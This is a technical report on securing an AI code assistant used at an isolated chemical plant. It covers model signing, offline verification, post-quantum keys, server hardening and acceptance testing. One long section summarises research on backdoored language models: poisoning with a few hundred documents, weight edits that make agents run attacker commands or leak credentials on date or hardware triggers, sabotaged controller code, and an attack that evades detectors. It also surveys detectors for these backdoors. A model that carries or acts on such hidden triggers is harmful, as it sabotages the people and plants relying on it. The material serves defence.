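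OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub, Kaggle, that automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity. Producers do not have to change how they work, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the files. Someone who uploads a model using a stolen password also gets a valid signature.

The Kaggle design also gives the hub more power, because the hub confirms the uploader's identity and requests the certificate itself. An attacker who controls the hub might therefore be able to sign a false model under a real producer's name. The transparency log would record the event, but the producer would have to monitor the log to notice. When a producer signs a model before upload, a compromised hub cannot alter it without breaking the signature. A vendor choosing between two copies of a base model should therefore prefer the one the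 model's producer signed.

### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI sorts signing practices into three levels. They describe how much the signed records tell a buyer.

| Level | What it adds | Example for the vendor's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1: basic artifact integrity | links the exact files to a signer | the vendor signs the five-file manifest |
| 2: signature chaining and lineage | links the signature to those on the model's inputs | the vendor's record also points to the producer's signature on the base model |
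| 3: structured attestations and policy | adds signed details about training and testing, which software can check against rules | the plant's system rejects the package if the pump-control test results are missing |

OMS by itself provides level 1. The format has a place for extra information, but when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the specification in 2025, they said support for it was still to come. To reach level 3 now, a vendor can sign separate provenance statements and test results that refer to the same root digest. People working on the standard have not settled how these records should fit together. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that the model signature, the provenance statement and the bill of materials can all use the in-toto format and the same kind of bundle.

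A vendor can reach level 2 only if its suppliers sign as well. If the base model has no signature, the chain starts with the vendor. CoSAI expects mixtures of signed and unsigned components to be common and advises buyers to make whatever checks are still possible. The plant could accept the vendor's signature on the complete package and record that nobody has confirmed the origin of the base weights.

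### Who signs models now

According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, which made NGC the first major hub to offer signed models at scale. A vendor that starts from an NVIDIA model, as Rockwell did, could download it from NGC and check the signature before fine-tuning.

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing checks. In July 2025 OpenSSF described Google's work on Kaggle as a prototype, but on the same page it also described OMS as integrated into the hub. The status of signing on Hugging Face, the hub a vendor is most likely to use, is less clear. In April 2025 Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face among its hopes for the future. Producers can upload a signature file with the model without waiting for a hub to add the feature.

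Sigstore added many features to the tool during 2025 but seems to have released no new version in the first half of 2026. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, was still the version in Sigstore's documentation in June 2026. The package page lists the tool as alpha software, although Sigstore called version 1.0 its first stable release. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the guide to a modified copy of the tool, describes some additions that would suit a plant. One command computes a model's root digest without signing it, and another checks that local files match a signed container image (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run).

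Few users seem to check signatures. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (July 2026) reported that most teams still load weights without verifying a signature or digest. This is one engineer's impression, but Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no common pattern of such checks in public code. Many base models will therefore reach vendors unsigned or with a signature that nobody has verified.

Even if the base model is unsigned, the plant can require a signature from its own vendor. The vendor has the complete package and a contract with the plant, and can sign the package in minutes with a free tool. It can also compare the unsigned base model's digest with one from the producer's own site, record where that digest came from, and include the weights in the manifest it signs.

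## Managing keys and verifying signatures in isolated plants

Some of the information needed to check a signature, such as which keys are still valid, changes over time, and online tools download it. In one Sigstore example, the container-signing program Cosign fetches this information automatically because the user has not supplied it as a file. The chemical plant's technician has no connection, so the information must arrive on the drive with the model.

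### What the technician carries in

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model package | the files to check |
| Signature file (the bundle) | holds the vendor's signature and certificate, proof of the transparency log entry, and the time of signing |
| Trusted root file | lists the public keys of the certificate authority, the log and the timestamp service |
| Signer's identity, taken from the contract | tells the technician whose signature to accept |
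| Verification program | runs the check |

The log proof is small because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, as Sentry does with blocks of weights. In a log of eight entries, the proof for the vendor's entry is three digests. The program combines the entry with each in turn and should arrive at the digest at the top of the tree, which the log has signed. In a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 digests, or just under 1 KB.

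An isolated plant sees only one copy of the log. A dishonest log operator could give it a copy with a false entry that is missing from everyone else's. Independent witnesses guard against this by adding their own signatures to the top digest, so the plant should require those signatures where available.

The program also has to confirm that the vendor signed while the Sigstore certificate was valid, because the certificate expires soon after signing, long before the technician reaches the plant. This requires a trustworthy record of the signing time. The offline bundle in *How to verify downloaded cosign signatures* has fields for the time the log recorded the entry and for a separate timestamp. With either one, an inaccurate clock at the plant doesn't affect the check.

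### When the trusted root file goes stale

GitHub, which hosts code and signs build records with Sigstore, advises exporting a new root file with every delivery of signed material, because keys can be changed or revoked after an export. If the technician exports the file in March, anything signed before then will continue to verify. A package signed in October will verify only if the signing service has kept the same keys, and it typically changes them a few times a year. If the keys have changed, the program rejects the genuine package, which the technician will at least notice. But if the service revokes a key in June, the plant gets no warning and continues to accept signatures made with it.

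The plant also needs a way to verify the new file. Sigstore distributes its root files through The Update Framework (TUF), a system of signed and numbered lists. Petrov (2026) describes how these lists record the name, size and hash of each file, so a program can detect a substituted file. The first TUF root has to arrive by a separate secure route, for example by hand when the vendor installs the server.

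Some systems put an expiry date on the whole set of trust files. Stella Ops uses 90 days in its example for isolated sites. A plant that updated these files only at its yearly shutdown would have an expired set for about nine months of the year. It can avoid this by checking packages at a transfer station, a computer at the edge of the control network that staff can update monthly without touching production systems. Once the station accepts a package, the plant can sign the manifest with its own key. The server inside the control network then needs only the plant's public key to verify the manifest, but the plant has another private key to protect.

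Offline checks can also miss a change in a repository's ownership. GitHub's program compares the expected repository name with the name in the certificate, but cannot detect whether somebody else has since taken over that name, so GitHub recommends comparing the repository's permanent ID as well. This matters when the plant installs an open-source inference server. If the server comes as a container, Red Hat's mirroring tool can copy both the container and its signature into an isolated site, as Ahmad, Stockwell and colleagues (2025) show in *How to verify container signatures in disconnected OpenShift*.

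### Choosing who issues and holds the keys

A company that wants Sigstore's short-lived certificates without a public log can run a private instance. It could also use its existing certificate authority, or give each plant a public key and keep the private key in a security device.

| Arrangement | What someone has to run | What the plant needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Sigstore | certificate authority, log, login service and root-file distribution | the private instance's root file | several services to maintain |
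| Company certificate | certificate authority | root certificate and revocation list | trusted timestamps need a separate service |
| Hardware-held key without a certificate | one security device and a backup | one public key | every plant must change its settings when the key changes |

These options can overlap, since a security device can also hold the private key behind a company certificate. The model-signing tool works with a private Sigstore instance through the `--trust_config` option, which Sigstore added in version 1.1.0.

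A private Sigstore instance makes most sense for a manufacturer with many plants and frequent releases. Its log has few outside observers, so it protects less against a dishonest operator than the public log does. For a vendor that delivers one release a year to isolated plants, a company certificate with a key held in hardware and a trusted timestamp is probably the better choice. The vendor should keep a second hardware device in another building, because losing the only one would interrupt releases.

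### Stolen keys, expired certificates, withdrawn models and old versions

Suppose a thief copies the vendor's signing key in April and the vendor notices in June. If its releases have trusted timestamps, the vendor can tell customers to reject anything signed after March. Without timestamps, the thief can put any date on a forgery, so the plant has to reject the key entirely and wait for the vendor to sign its genuine releases again. The theft need not cause a shutdown, because the assistant already installed can keep running if its root digest matches the vendor's list of genuine releases.

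The easiest defence for a plant that installs one release a year is to verify the package by phone. Before installation, the technician calls a named contact at the vendor, using a number from the contract, and reads out the package's root digest. This takes perhaps ten minutes and stops an attacker who has stolen only the signing key. Storing the key in a hardware device makes it much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the vendor's signing computer can still use the device to sign files.

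A certificate can expire before the equipment is retired. The vendor's certificate might last three years and the plant's server fifteen. If the server's disk fails in year eight, the technician will reinstall the archived package, and a program that checks the certificate's expiry date against the system clock will reject it. Setting the clock back would avoid the error but also make other expired certificates look valid.

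A trusted timestamp allows a signature to be verified after the signing certificate expires, if the verification program uses the timestamp. The plant should archive the timestamp, root certificates and verification program with the package, then practise restoring them on a spare machine at each yearly shutdown, which might take a few hours. The timestamp service's own certificate will also expire, so someone has to add a newer timestamp to the old evidence before then.

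If the vendor discovers that one release writes faulty pump code, it should publish that release's root digest in a signed list of withdrawn models. Revoking the signing key instead could make plants reject the vendor's sound releases as well. The list should carry a serial number and date so that plants can notice if a list is missing or outdated. Each month, the technician can bring the latest list to the transfer station and compare it with the plant's record of installed models. The transfer is short and requires no change to the production server.

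If a code assistant is on the list, engineers can stop using it the same day and write code by hand until the next stop. A predictive model that helps balance loads is harder to remove, so a match should alert the operators rather than switch the model off automatically. The plant also needs a record of which model version wrote each controller program, because faulty code may already be running.

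An attacker can also bring back a known flaw by reinstalling an old release, whose signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the vendor can include a version number in a signed statement, and the server can store the highest number it has accepted and reject anything lower. It is better to store this number in a security chip than in an ordinary file, which an intruder with administrator rights could reset.

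Rollback protection becomes a nuisance when a new release fails during the yearly stop and the plant has good reason to return to the previous one. The plant should obtain a permit from the vendor before the stop, because waiting for one during it could use up the maintenance window. The permit should name the previous release's digest and expire when the stop ends. Requiring two people to use it adds a few minutes.

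### Which algorithms can resist a quantum computer

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key, much as anyone can break the earlier toy signature by factoring 55 into 5 and 11. This threatens both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the main families in use. Nobody has built such a machine, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). But Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that companies including Microsoft have warned that one could appear within five years. Hash functions such as SHA-256 should hold up much better, so a digest the plant records today should still identify the same package later.

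Sigstore originally allowed only one signature method, ECDSA on the P-256 curve with SHA-256 hashing. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the security company removed this restriction. Cosign users can now choose the algorithm for signing ordinary files, and Trail of Bits implemented two post-quantum algorithms, ML-DSA and LMS, to test the design. A vendor should not assume that the model-signing tool accepts the same keys as Cosign.

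ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and a third algorithm, SLH-DSA, rely only on hash functions. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the vendor chooses two secret numbers for each of the 256 bits in a digest and publishes the digests of all 512 secrets. To sign, the vendor reveals one secret from each pair, depending on whether the corresponding bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published list. Each key can safely sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more secrets that a forger could recombine.

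LMS combines many such one-time keys, and the signer has to keep track of which ones it has used. Restoring a signing machine from an old backup could therefore be dangerous. Hayden-IO (2026), a Sigstore developer, marked LMS as not to be used because no Sigstore program will support it. SLH-DSA doesn't need this record-keeping, but in 2025 Sigstore was still waiting for Go, a programming language it uses, to support SLH-DSA. In April 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, drafted extra versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make a limited number of signatures, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These might suit a vendor with a few releases a year.

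Post-quantum signatures are much larger than conventional ones. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) gives 70 to 72 bytes for a P-256 signature, 3,309 for ML-DSA-65 and 4,627 for ML-DSA-87. A few extra kilobytes are negligible in a 16 GB model, but they add up in a public log with many entries. Sigstore's developers are therefore redesigning the service around its log, according to Transparency.dev Summit's *Simplicity through Transparency*. Transparency.dev reports that Tessera, a program for running transparency logs, already supports ML-DSA.

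Company certificates may be ready sooner. A Red Hat plan for its software-building system includes certificates with ML-DSA keys, alone or combined with ECDSA, but leaves out Sigstore's short-lived certificates. In the meantime, the vendor can sign the manifest with ML-DSA using a separate program and deliver that signature with the usual one. The plant should require both signatures to be valid, because if it accepted either one, a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

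### What the official timetables require

| Date | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | approved post-quantum algorithms in new products | US national security systems |
| By 31 December 2030 | post-quantum methods for agreeing encryption keys | the most important US federal systems |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated (discouraged but still permitted) | NIST standards |
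| By 31 December 2031 | post-quantum signatures | the most important US federal systems |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed | NIST standards |

The NIST dates come from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026), which covers code signing separately. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* gives dates of 2030 for Australia and 2031 to 2035 for Canada. The US deadlines do not directly bind a private chemical plant, but they will affect vendors that also sell to the government.

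### The lattice results and the December warnings

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal version of its Claude model. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA relies on, while the other three support the security of lattice systems.

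For a fixed number of lattice components, the attack's cost grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is one measure of the lattice's size. This is much slower than exponential growth. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ becomes 2²⁵⁶ times as large, while *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* becomes only 2¹⁷ times as large. But ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains security by adding components, so its users cannot work out the cost of a real attack from this comparison.

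In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA. Older attacks need less computation but are still far from practical. The panel expects the new attack to improve, but advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move.

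The panel also recommends the highest security level that each application can support. In March, before these results, Hayden-IO reported that cryptographers generally considered the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, enough for signing. For a model package that must remain trustworthy for twenty years, ML-DSA-87 seems the better choice because it adds little to the download size.

A separate warning concerns cryptography the plant may already use. On 2 December, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. *UK cyber agency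 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers, but would not name the algorithms.

Cryptographers disagree about what the NSA's guidance implies. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves, including Sigstore's P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the NSA had already specified the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so its new list may not reflect a new attack. This weakens Valsorda's inference but does not show that P-256 is safe. A vendor that signs with its own certificate could move to P-384 now if its customers' tools accept it, and add an ML-DSA signature once those tools can verify one.

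### Why a twenty-year signature needs a replacement path now

Suppose the plant buys a server in 2027 and expects to use it until 2047. NIST's standards will disallow today's signature algorithms after 2035, and NIST estimates that replacing them across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. If the plant stops for maintenance once a year, it has nine opportunities to replace the algorithms by the end of 2035.

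The update that adds a new signature algorithm needs a signature that the server already accepts. If forgers break the old algorithm first, the server can no longer tell the genuine update from a fake. The plant would then have to replace the trusted keys by hand, or replace the hardware if its designers made those keys permanent. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

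The plant should therefore ask for a server that can accept new algorithms and root keys, and have the vendor demonstrate a replacement before accepting delivery. Ideally, the server would come with a second root key for a post-quantum algorithm. A hash-based key would be a useful backup to ML-DSA, which is lattice-based, because better attacks on lattices would not affect it. New post-quantum designs can fail quickly. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme.

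Packages already in the archive need new signatures too. While the old algorithm is still secure, the plant can verify each package again and sign its manifest with the new key. If the plant waits until someone can forge the old signatures, it will have to rely on digests it recorded earlier and stored where an attacker could not change them.

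## Hidden behaviour trained into a genuine, signed model

Suppose the vendor trains its adapter on 10,000 controller programs, and someone has slipped in a few hundred that leave out the dry-running cut-off for one make of pump. The adapter learns this omission along with everything else. The vendor scans the package, finds no malicious code and signs it. At the chemical plant every digest matches, because nobody has altered the files. Neither the scan nor the signature check tests what the adapter has learned.

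Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The model behaves normally under almost all other conditions, so ordinary use rarely exposes the backdoor.

The backdoor could come from the public web pages that the producer used for training, from the vendor's fine-tuning data, or from an adapter made by someone else. Someone with access to the weights can also plant one without any training. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten neurons in a model with 8 billion weights. The model then issued a chosen command in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger, and in none of those without it. Checking the signature would reveal such a change only if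 it was made after signing.

Standard performance tests may not reveal the change. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), another edited model's pass rate on a set of agent tasks fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. A buyer who had never tested the original model would have no reason to find 42% suspicious.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

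*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The study trained 72 models from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

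The same pattern held when an existing 8-billion-weight model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The vendor therefore can't rely on thousands of good programs to dilute a few hundred bad ones.

Gibberish is simple to teach, and an engineer would notice it at once. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to make the models run an attacker's command whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. They then turned the models into command-line agents with three rounds of clean training.

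The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1% for the smallest. With 32 attempts per prompt, the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 8%. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. On clean inputs, the poisoned models performed the same as unpoisoned ones.

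The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. The largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first round and 92.7% after the last. Souly and colleagues did find that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but a vendor shouldn't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model.

Hu and colleagues' 0.1% of poison is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate stayed above zero. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence for simple, disruptive behaviour, but planting a reliable command probably takes far more poison. Neither experiment involved control code.

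### Detecting backdoored adapters

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes the company's two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Before relying on any such product, the plant should ask which base models and attacks the developer tested, and how many clean adapters the product flagged. Published detectors can perform very well on one collection of adapters, but those results can depend heavily on what the collection contained.

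*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines an adapter's weights without running the model, so the defender doesn't need to guess the trigger. The detector breaks down the correction *BA* that the adapter adds to each layer into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. With three singular values of 10, 1 and 1, the first direction accounts for 83% of the total, compared with 33% if they are 4, 4 and 4. The detector computes several statistics of this kind and flags adapters whose values are unusual.

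The method separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on held-out sets for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The workshop version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reports 97% accuracy on 500 adapters, with false alarms below 2%. The vendor's adapter might still look unusual even if it is clean, because few public adapters write controller code.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two ways of detecting a backdoored adapter, inspecting its weights and running it on probe prompts. Running the adapter can miss a backdoor if none of the prompts resemble the unknown trigger. Simple measures of the size of the adapter's weight update, *BA*, separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly without any prompts. But all the adapters were for one small model with 1.5 billion weights.

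These results may not hold against an attacker who knows how the detector works, a problem that *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* leaves to future work. *Causal Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open Weight LoRA Models* provides some evidence of evasion. It reports that its attack, tested on six LoRA models, resisted leading defences better than earlier attacks did. The attack also reduced accidental activations by 50 to 70%, which makes discovery by chance less likely.

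Two other tools are for buyers who want to use an adapter they don't fully trust. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) checks each input while the adapter runs. Obidov and Guo found that about 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the model stay steady on clean inputs but spike when a trigger appears. Their tool rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs, with few errors on clean ones. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the adapter by comparing it with its base model. The repair takes less than 20 seconds but assumes that the base model is clean. A repaired adapter may also write different code, so the plant would have to test it again.

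### Detecting backdoors in whole models

Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger. It first prompts the model with special markers from the model's chat template, which can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of the data that planted the backdoor. It then tests suspicious pieces of text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates.

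Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a cloud service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, whereas sabotaged controller code would vary with the request. In the nearest published test, which involved six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the scanner found a working trigger for most of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

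*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model will output some of the poisoned data it was trained on. Of 512 texts that a backdoored model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This was a hard case because the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, not a fixed phrase. The test covered only the sampling step, so it shows a weakness in the premise but doesn't measure how well the whole scanner works.

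Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to build a detector for their own attack. Without access to the original model, it flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. A buyer who has the declared base model can do better by comparing the weights, because fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas this attack makes large changes to a few groups of them. In the running example, the vendor delivers the base weights unchanged, so a digest that matches the producer's is enough to rule out an edit after release.

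Switching off a backdoor in a whole model is harder. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 models in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) by adjusting the models' internal signals while they ran. Adjustments made without knowing the trigger worked no better than random ones. The plant should replace any model it has good reason to suspect.

### Acceptance testing with the plant's own tasks

The chemical plant can also run an acceptance test, which checks the assistant's behaviour before it goes into service and can reveal faults whatever their cause. The test might use 200 programming tasks from the plant's past projects, such as filling a tank or switching between two pumps. Each task needs a requirement that a computer can check, for example that the pump stops within two seconds of a low-level signal. The plant should keep the tasks secret, because a vendor that had seen them could train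 the assistant to pass.

The plant would run each program on a simulated controller connected to a simple model of the pumps and tanks, then introduce faults such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor. A reviewer can easily overlook a missing cut-off in tidy code, but the simulator would show the pump running dry. The simulation should include the plant's existing safety limits, such as an independent trip that stops a pump when it overheats. If a program passes only because the trip stopped the pump, the test should count it as a failure. The test should also reject any program that tries to change a limit.

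Running the same tasks on the previous release shows which results have changed, even when the totals match. If the old and new versions both pass 188 tasks, the new one may still fail six that the old one passed, and an engineer should read those six programs first. The plant can also run the base model without the adapter to see which faults the adapter introduced, but a backdoor in the base model would affect both runs.

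Small changes to irrelevant details can expose behaviour that a fixed set of tasks would miss. *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* (Underhill, 2025) reports that mentioning politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet could increase severe flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code by nearly 50%, even when they were irrelevant to the programming task. Such behaviour matters to a buyer even if nobody introduced it deliberately. The plant could write each of its 200 tasks in 25 versions, with different site names, suppliers and comments, giving 5,000 tests. The safety functions should be the same in all 25 versions of a task.

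*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so no test with an earlier date could reveal this behaviour. To test separately for date triggers, the plant can set the clock on an isolated test machine to various dates in the years when it expects to use the assistant.

The test machine should also match the production server. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) showed that an attacker can use these differences as a trigger. The compromised model wrote code with exploitable flaws on one chosen type of hardware and was otherwise harmless. *Weight2Shell* (CertiK, 2026) describes a set of weights that did nothing unusual on an NVIDIA GPU but ran a command on an Apple computer. If the vendor tests its assistant in a data centre, the results may not hold on the plant's server.

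For the same reason, the plant should repeat the tests after any change to the weights, adapter, template, inference server or processor. It can run most of them on a spare machine months before the yearly shutdown.

### The chance of finding a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in one input in 100,000, and the plant's 5,000 tests are a random sample of such inputs. Each test has a 99.999% chance of missing the trigger, so the chance that at least one test meets it is

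1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The plant would miss the trigger about 95% of the time. The table shows how many tests it would need to miss it less often, assuming each test takes 30 seconds on one machine.

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 42 hours |
| 50,000 | 39% | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 63% | 35 days |
| 300,000 | 95% | 104 days |

If all 5,000 tests pass, the plant can be 95% confident only that the assistant fails on fewer than about one input in 1,670. The tests are useful for finding ordinary errors, but a careful attacker would choose a much rarer trigger. Engineers who sent 200 requests on each of 250 working days would make 50,000 requests a year and have a 39% chance of meeting the trigger in the first year.

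The real chance of detection could be higher or lower. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. If partial triggers made activation ten times as common, 5,000 tests would have a 39% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. But attackers can train a model not to respond to partial triggers, and a trigger such as a future date may never occur in a random sample. The chance of detection would also be lower if the simulator failed to detect the harm once the trigger appeared.

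### Research attacks and real cases

Poisoning is a concern because it can require few resources, can survive later training and may leave normal test scores almost unchanged. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were also more susceptible.

The sceptical view is that nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft says it has not seen any attacker use Zeng and colleagues' technique. There also seems to be no confirmed public case of a backdoor in a model's weights disrupting an industrial plant. Attackers who want access to computers can get it faster with a stolen password or a malicious software package. Sabotaged control code would have to get past the engineer's review and the plant's independent safety systems.

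The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because few people look for learned backdoors and their effects can resemble ordinary mistakes. Düzgün found five malicious models on Hugging Face, but these had poisoned templates, and a search for poisoned templates doesn't show how many models have backdoors in their weights.

For the chemical plant, an ordinary programming error by the assistant seems much more likely than deliberate sabotage. That alone justifies acceptance testing, since a pump without its cut-off runs dry whether the cause was error or sabotage. Searching for rare triggers makes more sense for the vendor, which knows exactly which data went into an adapter and can check it once for all its customers.

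## Isolating and monitoring a model while it runs

A package can pass every scan, signature check and acceptance test and still contain something harmful, and the inference server that runs it may have its own flaws. The chemical plant therefore needs to limit what an attacker could do after taking over the assistant's server. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA and four other US government bodies published on 29 April 2026, applies the same thinking to whole plants. Under zero trust, defenders assume that an attacker has already broken in, so no user, device or program gets access merely because it is inside the network.

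CISA says that applying office-style zero trust unchanged to a plant is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Plant operators have to work out beforehand what each automatic shutdown would do to their equipment.

### Flaws in the inference server

vLLM, a popular inference server, had several serious flaws in 2026. The worst let an attacker run commands on the server by sending it a specially made video link. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains how the attack worked. Programs normally keep their data at random memory addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where to aim. When vLLM received a broken image, it returned an error message that contained one of these addresses, which cut the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight. A separate bug in a video decoder then let the attacker overwrite memory and take control.

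Orca Security rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and says an attacker did not need to log in. Orca knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports that vLLM is downloaded over 3 million times a month, but this figure doesn't reliably indicate how many servers are exposed, because automated builds probably account for many of the downloads.

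A fixed version, 0.14.1, was available when the flaw became public on 2 February. Companies that had bought vLLM inside another product sometimes waited longer. Red Hat added three more update notices for its own products to NVD's entry on 29 June, 147 days after the flaw became public. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw Critical and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards. The chemical plant could face a similar wait, since it gets its inference server from the vendor. But its assistant handles only text, so the vendor can turn off image and video input, which should block this attack route without an update.

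Security settings can fail too. When `trust_remote_code` is off, vLLM should ignore any Python code in a model package. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* reports that two vLLM files switched the option on regardless until version 0.18.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, which seems to describe the same fault, scores it 8.8 and calls it an incomplete fix of two earlier flaws, one of them from 2025. The fault mainly affects servers that load NemotronVL or Kimi K2.5 models. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes another flaw, in which a check did nothing when Python ran in its optimised mode, so an attacker could run code on the server through a malicious model. Version 0.22.0 fixed it.

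*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the packages that language-model projects rely on and found a median of 56.2 months between the introduction of a security flaw and its disclosure. Developers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure. When the fix came afterwards, it took a median of 25 days. A plant that updates its server once a year would be exposed for much longer, and it also needs some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet.

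### Layers around the assistant's server

The table shows how the plant could set up the assistant's server, what damage each control would contain, and what it would cost.

| Control | Setting on the plant's server | What it contains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user account | the inference server runs without administrator rights | malicious code cannot install drivers or switch off monitoring | no delay; someone has to set file and GPU permissions |
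| Read-only weights | a different account owns the model package | an intruder cannot alter the model on disk | no delay; updates need a separate login |
| System-call filter | the kernel allows only the calls seen in testing | malicious code cannot open a command shell | usually a tiny delay; new tests after each update |
| Container or virtual machine | the assistant cannot see the machine's other programs | a break-in does not spread to them | little delay for a container; more memory and a second operating system to patch for a virtual machine |
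| Outbound block | an external firewall lets the server answer four workstations and contact nothing else | an intruder cannot send out stolen data or take commands from outside | no noticeable delay; online licence checks stop working |
| Separate credentials | the assistant's account works on this server only | a stolen password opens one system | more accounts to manage |
| Tool limits | the assistant can read projects and run the simulator, but cannot load code into controllers | bad output reaches machinery only through an engineer | extra steps for engineers |

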